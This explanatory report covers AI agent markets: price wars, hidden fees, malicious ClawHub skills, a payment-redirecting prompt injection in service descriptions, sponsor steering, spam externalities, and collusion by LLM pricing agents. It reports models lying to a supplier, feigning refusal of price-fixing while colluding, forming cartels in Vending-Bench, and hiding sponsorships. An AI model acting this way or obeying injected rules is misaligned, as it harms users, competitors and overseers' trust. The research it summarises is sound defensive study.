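Price is the easiest thing for a buying agent to compare, so we might expect competition at least to keep prices low and stable. Karten and colleagues, who also ran the Lemon Market fraud experiment, tested this in a simulation called The Crash. Five shops, each run by an AI agent, sell an identical product for 365 days. The customers are simple programs. About 30 of them shop each day, and each looks at three randomly chosen shops and always buys from the cheapest.

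Each of the five shops starts with $500. It pays $1 for each unit of stock, $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% on its cash. If the shops shared sales equally, a price of about $1.33 would cover their costs. A shop that runs out of money closes permanently.

| Model running all five shops | Shops that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
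| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The Gemini shops undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Once most had closed, the survivor raised its price to more than three times the cost. The GPT 5.4 shops followed a similar pattern, while the Claude shops settled on a price that kept all of them in business. Each figure covers only 15 shops, from three runs of the simulation, so the exact percentages could easily change.

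Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the shops to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When customers saw only one shop's price and three of the shops had this instruction, between 13% and 20% of shops went bankrupt. But when customers compared all five prices, more than 65% went bankrupt with every model, even when all five shops had the instruction.

This happens because the cheapest shop takes every sale as long as it has stock. A shop that sold nothing would run out of money in 51 days, mostly because of the cash tax. Without the tax it would last 250 days, long enough to correct a bad price. The simulation also didn't allow new shops to open, whereas in a permissionless market a price of $3.42 for something that costs $1 would attract new sellers. The Crash therefore probably exaggerates how often markets would collapse and how long high prices would last.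 It still shows that agents can respond to competition in ways that hurt both themselves and their later customers.

One remedy was to train a shop to keep its price stable. With such shops in the market, the survival rate of ordinary rivals rose from 0% to 68%. But shops that all refuse to undercut one another come close to tacit collusion, which keeps prices high without any agreement.

A price war over audits does damage long before any provider goes bankrupt, because reputation stops keeping providers honest once the price falls below a minimum, which is $8.78 in the reputation example.

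### Why competition can preserve hidden charges

In 2006 the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed that competition may not remove charges that some buyers overlook, even when those charges would be easy to expose. Typical examples are expensive printer ink and hotel extras.

Suppose auditors advertise a low price, then charge $6 to convert the report to a format that the buyer's software can read. The conversion costs the auditors nothing. Alert buyers foresee the charge and convert the report themselves, which takes $1 worth of work. Other buyers overlook the charge and end up paying it. Suppose also that an audit costs $8 to produce and, for simplicity, that competition has pushed profits to zero.

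If half the buyers overlook the charge, it brings in an average of $3 per audit, so the advertised price falls to $5. An honest rival that includes the conversion has to charge $8.

| | Auditor with the hidden charge | Honest auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Alert buyer's total cost | $6 | $8 |
| Unaware buyer's total cost | $11 | $8 |

The honest auditor could warn everyone about the hidden charge, but it would pay for the warning and still win no customers. A buyer who believes the warning becomes alert, and an alert buyer does best by choosing the auditor with the hidden charge.

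In a 2015 book, Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued more broadly that if buyers have a weakness that offers an unusual profit, some seller will exploit it. Competition may then spread the manipulation, because sellers that refuse to use it lose business to those that do. An auditor that leaves out a persuasive but false sentence faces this problem if the sentence is worth $2.14 to its rivals.

#### Do capable buying agents solve the problem?

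A defender of markets can reply that both arguments depend on human ignorance or weakness. People don't read the terms, but an agent can read all of them in seconds. If every buyer had such an agent, no one would overlook the $6 charge, and sellers who priced honestly would win.

The reply is correct if nearly everyone has a capable agent. In the example, the hidden charge is unprofitable once fewer than one buyer in six overlooks it. If one in five overlooks it, the advertised price is $6.80. Unaware buyers pay $12.80 in total, while alert buyers pay $7.80 and so prefer this seller to an honest one charging $8.

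Better agents can also help the hidden charge persist. If an agent can convert the report for a fraction of a cent instead of $1, alert buyers gain from the scheme even when very few others pay the charge. They have no reason to switch to the honest auditor, because careless buyers pay part of their bill.

The experiments support the reply when the agent has the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every kind of manipulation in Magentic Marketplace. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose well while the program descriptions were reasonably accurate, but their success fell sharply when the sellers' claims no longer distinguished good programs from bad. A more careful agent can't recover information that no seller has provided, such as the number of hidden reasoning tokens behind a bill.

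Sellers will also adapt. Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to have more incentive to exploit agents' decision rules as agents handle more purchases, much as website owners learned to exploit search engines. They list deliberately obscured prices among the problems that agents may bring to markets. They also argue that agents could make new kinds of markets possible, because agents make it easier to find out what users want, check identities and enforce promises. Buyers could then take less on trust, but someone has to design and run the checks.

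### Users with stronger and weaker agents

Hidden charges move money from users with careless agents to users with careful ones. Differences in bargaining skill can also move money from users with weaker agents to users with stronger ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found this in a December 2025 experiment in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and everyone got a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and made deals without consulting the employees again.

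Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one run was real. It was an all-Opus run, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which run was real after rating the results.

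People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, differences of roughly 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

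People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a gap that could easily be chance. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the setting and incentives weren't especially competitive. Professional sellers might exploit a weak buying agent more.

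A cheaper model may also weigh price against quality differently from a more expensive one. Kireyev estimated how much extra each model would pay for a hotel with one more point in its review score, at a typical price of $250 a night. GPT-5.4 would pay $107, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222, and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, $500. Across all choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while another small model, Phi-4 Mini, averaged $393. The more expensive rooms were often better, but the users hadn't chosen to spend the extra $146, and a user who picks a cheap agent to save money could end up with a more expensive hotel.

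If many users rely on the same few models, these preferences also affect sellers. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI agents concentrate their purchases on fewer products than people do, and that a model update can substantially shift market shares. A provider could lose much of its business after an update without changing its price or quality.

Competition between buying agents could correct some of this if users switched to the agents that served them best, which would require knowing how well their own agent had done. The employees in Project Deal could see what they had bought, but not the better price another agent would have obtained. The quality of a buying agent can therefore be as hard for its user to judge as the quality of an audit.

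## When harming users or outsiders is profitable

A provider that fakes the $10 security audit harms its customer by leaving work out. Providers can also make money by doing active harm, such as copying a customer's passwords or attacking someone on a client's behalf. Market-driven alignment relies on the loss of future business to deter this. That doesn't work if customers don't notice the harm or can't tell who caused it, if one theft is worth more than the future business lost, if the buying agent takes a share of the money, or if the victims aren't customers at all.

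### Malicious skills in the ClawHub store

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, went viral in early 2026. Its users add skills, which are mostly written instructions for tasks such as summarising videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawHub is the public store for these skills. Its operator can remove skills, but at first anyone with an account more than a week old could publish one, and nobody checked who they were.

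The security company Koi found that 341 of the 2,857 skills it examined (12%) were malicious, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Of these, 335 required users to first install another program, which stole data from Apple computers. Koi's count later rose to 824 as the store grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). By 5 February, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that they took passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallet data, and secret keys for other computers and paid AI models. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the teams looked at different times and may have counted copies of the same skill differently.

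The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the store in June and found that the top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so a high position is valuable. Honest feedback rarely corrected a false score, because 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

A malicious skill is hard to notice because it runs while the agent does something the user asked for. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, explains that copying passwords can look like logging in, and collecting private files can look like gathering background for the task. Two of the skills also rewrote the agent's instructions so that it treated spreading the skill as part of its job. Installing a skill could therefore change the goals of a well-behaved agent.

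### One theft worth more than all future fees

A thief on ClawHub gives up hardly any future income, because people mostly share skills there for free. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group of skills with names such as "polymarketbtcassistant" that sent the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets to an outside account. Anyone with such a key can spend everything in the wallet. If a wallet holds $500, a publisher honestly earning $2 a month from the wallet's owner would need more than twenty years to make as much.

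Such a publisher loses little when it is caught, because it can start again under a new identity and never needs a good record for long. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and found that publishers put the same skill back in the store under new names or new authors.

### Harm that comes late or can't be traced

Some of the early ClawHub skills set up a scheduled task on the user's computer that stayed in contact with the attackers even after the user deleted the skill. A user who loses money months later may have installed dozens of other skills by then and may blame the wrong one. They may also have given the malicious skill a good rating long before the loss.

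Misdirected payments can also lead customers to blame the wrong party. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a study from Ariel University in Israel, reports 33 security flaws in three systems: CoralOS, a server through which agents hire and pay one another; uAgents, Fetch.ai's framework for building agents; and AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents.

In one of Louck's scenarios, an agent booking a business trip searches a marketplace for a payment service. One service's description contains an invented compliance rule requiring all payments to go to a certain address. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the money. The payment has valid signatures and the log looks normal, so the customer may well suspect the travel company.

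Louck gave eight models such a description 180 times each. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's address every time, Mistral Large in 99% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude 3 Haiku is small and cheap, so resisting the attack doesn't require an expensive model. An operator still has to choose a model that resists, and the user has to know which model that is.

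A better model doesn't help with the other flaws. For example, when CoralOS hires an agent on another server, it gets the payment address from that server and puts it into the escrow contract without checking whose it is. An attacker who controls the server can supply their own wallet address, and the escrow will then pay them.

Louck reports that these attacks succeeded every time they were run live, but this assumes that the attacker already controls a server or registry, or can read the system's logs. No real money moved in the tests. Nearly all the AP2 findings come from studying Google's sample code rather than a live service, and Google's reward programme for security reports declined them. The study shows what an attacker could do, but doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

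Louck also built a filter that sits between agents and payment services and checks signatures and payees. It stopped the false payment addresses in tests. However, it needs registries to sign their answers and someone to maintain a reliable record of which wallet belongs to whom. It also can't reach 14 of the 33 flaws.

### Buying agents that take commissions

A buying agent should choose what is best for its user, but its operator can also take money from sellers. Suppose auditors bid for the agent's recommendation. An honest auditor can offer at most its $2 profit per audit, while one that fakes audits can offer nearly all of its $9 profit. The operator earns most by recommending the faker, and a user who can't judge audits has no reason to switch agents.

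Unit 42 found a skill on ClawHub, "money-radar", that worked in a similar way. It offered comparisons of banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from an outside website, each with a link that tracked who had referred the customer. The skill's instructions required the agent to use those links every time. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a user who checked the recommendations on the first day could get different ones a week later.

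#### Experiments with sponsors

AI models often favour sponsors when an operator nudges them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated another team's experiment on twelve models. Each model played a travel assistant whose instructions mentioned a deal with certain airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable flight for $500 to $700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%.

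In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The ten models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The worst results involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. When instructed to promote payday lenders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 conversations with users who described money trouble. The other ten models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted these cases by keyword, so the totals may include a few warnings against the lenders.

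A simple defence against the expensive flights was to ask first for a neutral comparison table. The ten models then recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the two OpenAI models never did. So the models had the relevant facts and used them when asked. But the defence only works if the user is suspicious enough to ask and sees the answer before the purchase, and people use buying agents to avoid looking at every purchase. Maier and colleagues also don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve the payday-loan problem.

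#### Why disclosure may not be enough

A marketplace could require agents to label sponsored recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this on human shoppers who chose products with an AI's help. One in five products was sponsored, so shoppers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored product 20% of the time. When the AI actively promoted these products, adding a "Sponsored" label and warning shoppers in advance only slightly reduced how often they chose one, to 55.5%.

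An agent can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks, even when its recommendation honestly reflects the user's answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this kind of steering. Suppose the sponsor's headphones have an excellent battery but are heavy. The agent asks how long the battery should last but never asks about weight. The user answers truthfully, and the agent recommends the sponsor's headphones because they best fit the answers. A user who cares most about weight then gets the wrong headphones.

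The operator may not know that this is happening. Companies commonly try out two versions of a message and keep the one that leads to more sales. *TourMart* (2026), which concerns AI travel agents, points out that this test can't show whether a message helped travellers find a better trip or steered them to a worse one with a higher commission. A company that always keeps the version that sells more could therefore steer customers to worse trips without deciding to.

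Paid placement still seems to be rare in the tools that agents use. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 servers that offer tools to agents without a login and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). But only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The true share of servers with ads is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't see what servers show to customers who log in.

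Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard label to each ad, so that the user's software can display it regardless of what the model writes. This depends on the tool's operator filling in the label honestly, although software could catch some false labels by comparing them with the links.

Some users will prefer agents that charge them a fee and take nothing from sellers. But agents that take commissions have an advantage, because they look free to users who can't see the commission.

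### Services that harm outsiders

In all the cases so far, the customer would complain if they knew enough. In other trades, the buyer and the provider both get what they want, but the trade harms someone else. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a trade. Spam, fraud and attacks on other people's computers all have large harmful externalities.

Competition makes such services cheaper, which increases the harm. Suppose a hundred people would like to buy a spam campaign, and the maximum each would pay is spread evenly between $5 and $15. Each campaign costs the provider $8 and does $50 of damage to its recipients.

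| Price | Campaigns sold | Total gain to buyers and providers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 (few providers) | 30 | $165 | $1,500 |
| $10 | 50 | $225 | $2,500 |
| $8 (strong competition) | 70 | $245 | $3,500 |

Going from the top row to the bottom makes the traders $80 better off and everyone else $2,000 worse off. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply to trades like these.

Reputation and escrow make things worse in the same way. Without them, many spam sellers would take the money and send nothing. If half of them did, nobody would pay more than $7.50 for a campaign that costs $8, and the market would collapse like the market for audits, which for spam would be a good outcome. Reputation and escrow protect buyers of spam as well as buyers of audits, because reliable ratings let clients identify the spammers who deliver, and escrow lets clients pay only for spam that goes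 out.

Unit 42 describes a ClawHub skill, "letssendit", that had many users' agents send cryptocurrency to the skill's operator, who was planning to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' activity for real demand and pay too much. The operator could sell to them at a profit and repeat the scheme from a new wallet. The agents' users weren't necessarily unhappy, since some might also have made money from the later buyers. A record of profitable launches would have attracted more agents, which would have made the false demand more convincing.

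### When each agent does only a little harm

Externalities can arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose a thousand buying agents use the same server to look up prices. One extra lookup saves an agent's user 1 cent on average, but it slows the server and costs the other 999 users a hundredth of a cent each, or about 10 cents in total. Every agent does the extra lookup because its own user gains, so all thousand users end up worse off.

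Reputation can't correct this, because each agent is serving its user well. Better agents may even add to the load if they find more small savings. The danger is greater when agents react to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices.

### Does it help if some agents refuse?

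Developers train many AI models to refuse harmful requests, and a provider built on such a model may refuse to run a spam campaign. The client can then ask another provider. If each of 100 providers independently refuses 99% of the time, a client who asks them all has a 63% chance of finding one that accepts. With 300 providers, the chance is 95%.

The provider that refuses loses the sale, and may also lose honest customers. Suppose it spends 50 cents checking that each audit client owns the code, and raises its price to $10.50. An honest client gets the same audit and can save money by going to a rival that doesn't check. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this kind of disadvantage for agents with rigorous safety checks (*Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025), and suggest safety certificates that would let such agents charge more. This could work for checks that protect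 the buyer, but it is less clear why a buyer would pay extra for checks that protect only strangers.

Refusals can still reduce harm. If the cheap, capable providers all refuse and the remaining ones charge $13, clients buy only 20 spam campaigns instead of 70. Refusals are also more effective when many providers use the same model, because they tend to refuse the same jobs. If all hundred providers ran on one model, the client might find none willing to take the job.

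But operators choose their models, and the income from harmful jobs gives them a reason to choose one that accepts such work. They can also download some models and retrain them not to refuse. Even a model that does refuse harmful jobs may not know enough to recognise one. An agent auditing code can't tell from the code alone whether the client wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, and a client can split a suspicious job into ordinary-looking parts and give each to a different provider. Model refusals are therefore useful as one barrier among several, but people who profit from harmful work will keep looking for ways around them.

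### Who could stop harmful trades?

In their two papers, the DeepMind researchers propose taxes on harmful activity, exclusion of offenders, automatic pauses and barriers between agent markets and the ordinary economy. They present these as designs to develop and test, and they describe markets that have overseers, not permissionless ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* accepts that its plan needs some central enforcement, and warns that powerful people or the agents themselves could take control of the enforcer. In a market without an operator, it is unclear who could enforce the rules at all.

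#### Taxes

A tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes the trader take that harm into account. A tax of 10 cents per lookup would stop the thousand buying agents from doing lookups that save only 1 cent.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% the same as existing ones and a low fee for something new and verifiable. Repetition is sometimes useful, so each database would need its own way of valuing information.

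The owner of a shared resource can impose such a fee even if the wider market has no operator, because nobody can use the resource without going through the owner. The owner also has a reason to impose it, since a slow database loses customers. Spam is different because the people it harms don't control the market where clients buy it. A smart contract could tax every job, but it receives only a payment and a fingerprint of some document. The tax would therefore apply to honest audits as well as spam, and at $50 per job it would end both.

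The researchers also suggest very small taxes on every interaction between agents, to discourage them from flooding one another with requests, but acknowledge that this has drawbacks. For example, a 1-cent tax would make a lookup priced at a tenth of a cent eleven times as expensive, while a client buying a $10 spam campaign would hardly notice it.

#### Exclusion

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes linking every agent to its owner's verified legal identity before it can enter the market. Overseers could then cancel an offender's credentials, freeze its deposit and examine its past transactions. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of outlawing dealings with unregistered agents. These rules would make it much harder for offenders to return under a new identity, but the market would no longer be permissionless.

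Harmful skills are hard to keep out even when a store has an operator. ClawHub added automated scanners after the first attacks, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that users could download. OpenClaw removed them and banned the accounts only after Unit 42 reported them. Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two researchers labelled a sample of 180 skills by hand and judged that 69 needed review. When the sample is weighted to represent the pool it came from, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that needed review. That pool contained only 276 skills, so the figures may not hold for the whole store, and a skill can need review without being malicious.

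In a market without an operator, the companies around it could still exclude offenders to some extent. A catalogue can drop a listing, and the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins at a given address. One facilitator relayed most of the x402 payments on Base, so a block by that company alone would seriously inconvenience an offender. But the offender could switch to another facilitator or open another wallet. A company with this much power over who may trade is also effectively a gatekeeper.

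#### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast, and *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes similar circuit breakers for agents. A sudden jump in transactions, or one group of agents taking over a scarce resource, would trigger them. The response could range from raising fees for the agents involved to pausing all non-essential activity while overseers find the cause.

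A marketplace's developers could write an automatic pause into its smart contracts. The pause would stop only trades made through those contracts, and agents in a hurry could trade elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues also expect capable agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, so they recommend keeping the triggers secret. That is hard on a public blockchain, where anyone can inspect the contract. An attacker could also trigger the pause with cheap fake trades. Finally, someone has to decide when trading is safe to resume.

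#### Markets partly sealed off from the human economy

The most ambitious proposal is to keep agent markets separate from the wider economy. Agents would trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would approve actions with effects in the real world. A crash inside the market would do less damage outside, and an agent hired to send spam couldn't reach anyone's inbox without passing a check.

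A completely sealed market would be useless, because people want agents to affect the real world. Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict between safety and usefulness the leakage problem. They also doubt that human approval would be enough, since agents could make more requests than people can check, or manipulate the people checking them.

Today's agent markets are already open, since agents pay in stablecoins and act on the ordinary web. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that how open an agent economy is depends on many people's choices and that no single actor controls it. An operator who sealed off its own agents would make them less useful and lose customers to operators who didn't. A company could build a closed market, but the others would stay open. Governments could require barriers where agent markets meet banks, exchanges and important infrastructure, but they would have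 to coordinate, because an agent can trade from whichever country has the weakest rules.

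## Collusion between agents

Competition makes spam cheaper, but it also protects the users of honest services. The fourth premise of market-driven alignment is that providers compete and do not collude. If every provider of the $10 security audit charged $13.90, just below the $14 it is worth to the software firm, the firm would still buy but gain only 10 cents. The audits could all be honest and the ratings deserved, and nobody would complain, because no customer knows what the audit would have cost in a competitive market.

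### Explicit and tacit collusion

Explicit collusion is an agreement between rivals to fix prices or divide up customers. Tacit collusion keeps prices high without an agreement, because each seller expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. An agent can refuse explicit collusion and still collude tacitly. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that, in a business simulation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered an invitation to join a cartel with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

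Identical prices don't prove collusion. Competing providers with the same costs will charge about the same, and if computing gets more expensive they will all raise prices together. A price above cost isn't proof either, because reputation keeps providers honest only if they earn a premium, which was at least 78 cents in the audit example.

Collusion is easier to detect when costs or prices change. If the cost of performing an audit falls by $2, competition should lower the price by about as much, while a cartel can keep the $2. If one provider suddenly cuts its price, colluding rivals will cut theirs far enough to make the first cut unprofitable, and then all of their prices will gradually rise again.

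### When high prices can last

Suppose n providers sell identical audits and buyers always choose the cheapest. By all charging $13.90, the providers earn a total profit of M per period, or M/n each. A provider that charges a cent less gets every customer and earns almost M, but only once, because the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good. With a discount factor of d, keeping to the high price is worth at least as much as cheating when

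(M/n)/(1 − d) ≥ M,

or, rearranged,

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two providers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. For example, if two providers share ten customers a day at a price of $13.90, each earns $29.50 a day. A provider that undercuts by a cent earns $58.90 for one day and nothing afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.5, the future income it gives up is worth $29.50 today, so it gains nothing by cheating.

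M cancels out, so the condition is the same for any price between cost and $13.90. When the condition holds, high prices can last, but they may not, because the same providers could also settle on a price equal to cost. The condition assumes that nobody knows when the market will end. If everyone knows the last day, each provider will cheat on it. Cheating the day before then puts no future cooperation at risk, so providers will cheat that day too, and in theory the same reasoning rules out collusion from the first day.

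#### Faster price changes

AI agents can change prices far more often than people can, which brings the discount factor from one price change to the next closer to 1. For example, if a provider has an even chance of still being in business a month from now and its risk of closing is constant, its discount factor, ignoring interest, is 0.5 with monthly price changes and about 0.98 with daily ones.

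| Time between price changes | Discount factor per period | Most providers that can sustain a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| A month | 0.5 | 2 |
| A day | 0.977 | 43 |
| An hour | 0.99904 | 1,039 |

A cartel's stability depends on how long a member can profit from undercutting the others before they react. Being able to change prices hourly doesn't help if members take a month to notice a discount.

A high discount factor helps sustain collusion, but reputation also depends on it, which creates a problem for the marketplace's designer. The lasting identities and quick exposure of bad behaviour that help buyers punish fake audits also help colluding providers punish price cuts.

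#### Newcomers and secret discounts

High prices attract new providers, which can make collusion unsustainable. If ten providers with a discount factor of 0.9 can just hold the price at $13.90, an eleventh raises the minimum discount factor needed to 0.909, and they can no longer hold that price.

Newcomers without a reputation have to accept a discount, which gives the existing providers some protection. The discount was $7.78 in the audit example, so a newcomer to this cartel's market could charge $6.12 for its first audit, and would lose $1.88 on it if it did the work honestly. But the barrier is low, because the newcomer would then earn up to $5.90 on every later audit.

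Cartel members can also give secret discounts. Suppose two providers share ten customers a day and each customer picks one of them at random. Each provider gets five customers on average, but by chance it gets two or fewer on about one day in 18. It can't tell whether such a day was bad luck or the result of a secret discount by its rival. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that a cartel in this position can survive only if bad days sometimes lead to a price war, even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise members could cheat safely.

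### Programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that software can collude without being told to. The study used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running score of how well each one works. Two such programs sold similar products, each choosing one of 15 prices in every round. They couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

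The programs ended up charging more than competing sellers would. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, two programs typically reached about 0.85, three reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, which looks like the punishment in the theory. Both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

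Training took about 850,000 rounds in a typical setting, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Economists also disagree about what the programs learned. One explanation is that the programs learned to punish price cuts. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting instead that such programs stop experimenting too early and drop low prices before finding out how well they would work. If so, the high prices are partly a mistake, and a better learner might compete harder. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a program that has learned to punish price cuts will not stop when it gets better at learning.

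Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which began to use pricing software widely in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both stations had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in the stations' pricing.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent history of prices and sales and could leave notes for itself, but it couldn't send messages to its rival. Its instructions were to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

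The agents charged more than the competitive price, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales. The notes suggested that agents given the instructions that led to higher prices were more worried about starting a price war. An operator could therefore make its agent more collusive without intending to, and without writing anything a court would recognise as an instruction to collude.

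*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains why language models changed the debate about collusion. Older learning programs need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, so firms had reasons not to use them. Language models avoid both problems and take instructions in plain English.

The result is not specific to GPT-4, which is very old by late-2026 standards. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers to find out whether a supervisor could catch collusion by reading an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. They checked separately whether this text stated the agent's true intentions and whether it reflected what drove the price.

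The most collusive model openly stated a goal of cooperating, but its account of how it set its prices was inaccurate. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour also kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. So an agent can be honest about its reasoning and still collude. Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough on its own.

#### Dividing the market and rigging auctions

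Providers can collude by dividing a market between them, even if they charge different prices. If one audits only payment software and another only games, each has a monopoly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues let language models decide how much of several products to supply. The agents tended to specialise, and each came to dominate a different product, although nobody had told them to divide the market. Specialising can also be efficient, for example if each firm is better at making one of the products, so specialisation alone is weaker evidence of collusion than a high price.

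Agents that can talk to one another may collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers, eight rounds and a message channel. All the models tested used the channel to form cartels, negotiating minimum prices and then enforcing them. The theory predicts that cartels should collapse in such a short game with a known end, so these agents were not simply doing the calculation above.

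### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The most detailed record of agents forming cartels comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they run businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

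| Round in 2026 | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The three agreed on a minimum price, and broke 14 agreements between them |
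| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No model colluded |

In February, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, Claude World reports. They came from three different developers, so agents don't need to share a model to form a cartel. Opus 4.6 also got 40% off from a supplier after claiming to buy from no one else, when it had been ordering elsewhere.

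In one of the June round's five games, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered it anyway, reasoning that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" (*Andon Labs' Fable 5 on Vending-Bench (2026)*). In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of its emails were about coordinating prices.

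#### The $2.15 agreement

The July models knew that their rivals were also AI models, but each went by a human name, so none knew which model each rival was. They all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns an average of about 22 cents for every drink sold on the street. A machine that undercuts the others by a cent and sells every drink earns 64 cents a drink. The formula therefore gives each machine an incentive to undercut the others, and Sol did so immediately.

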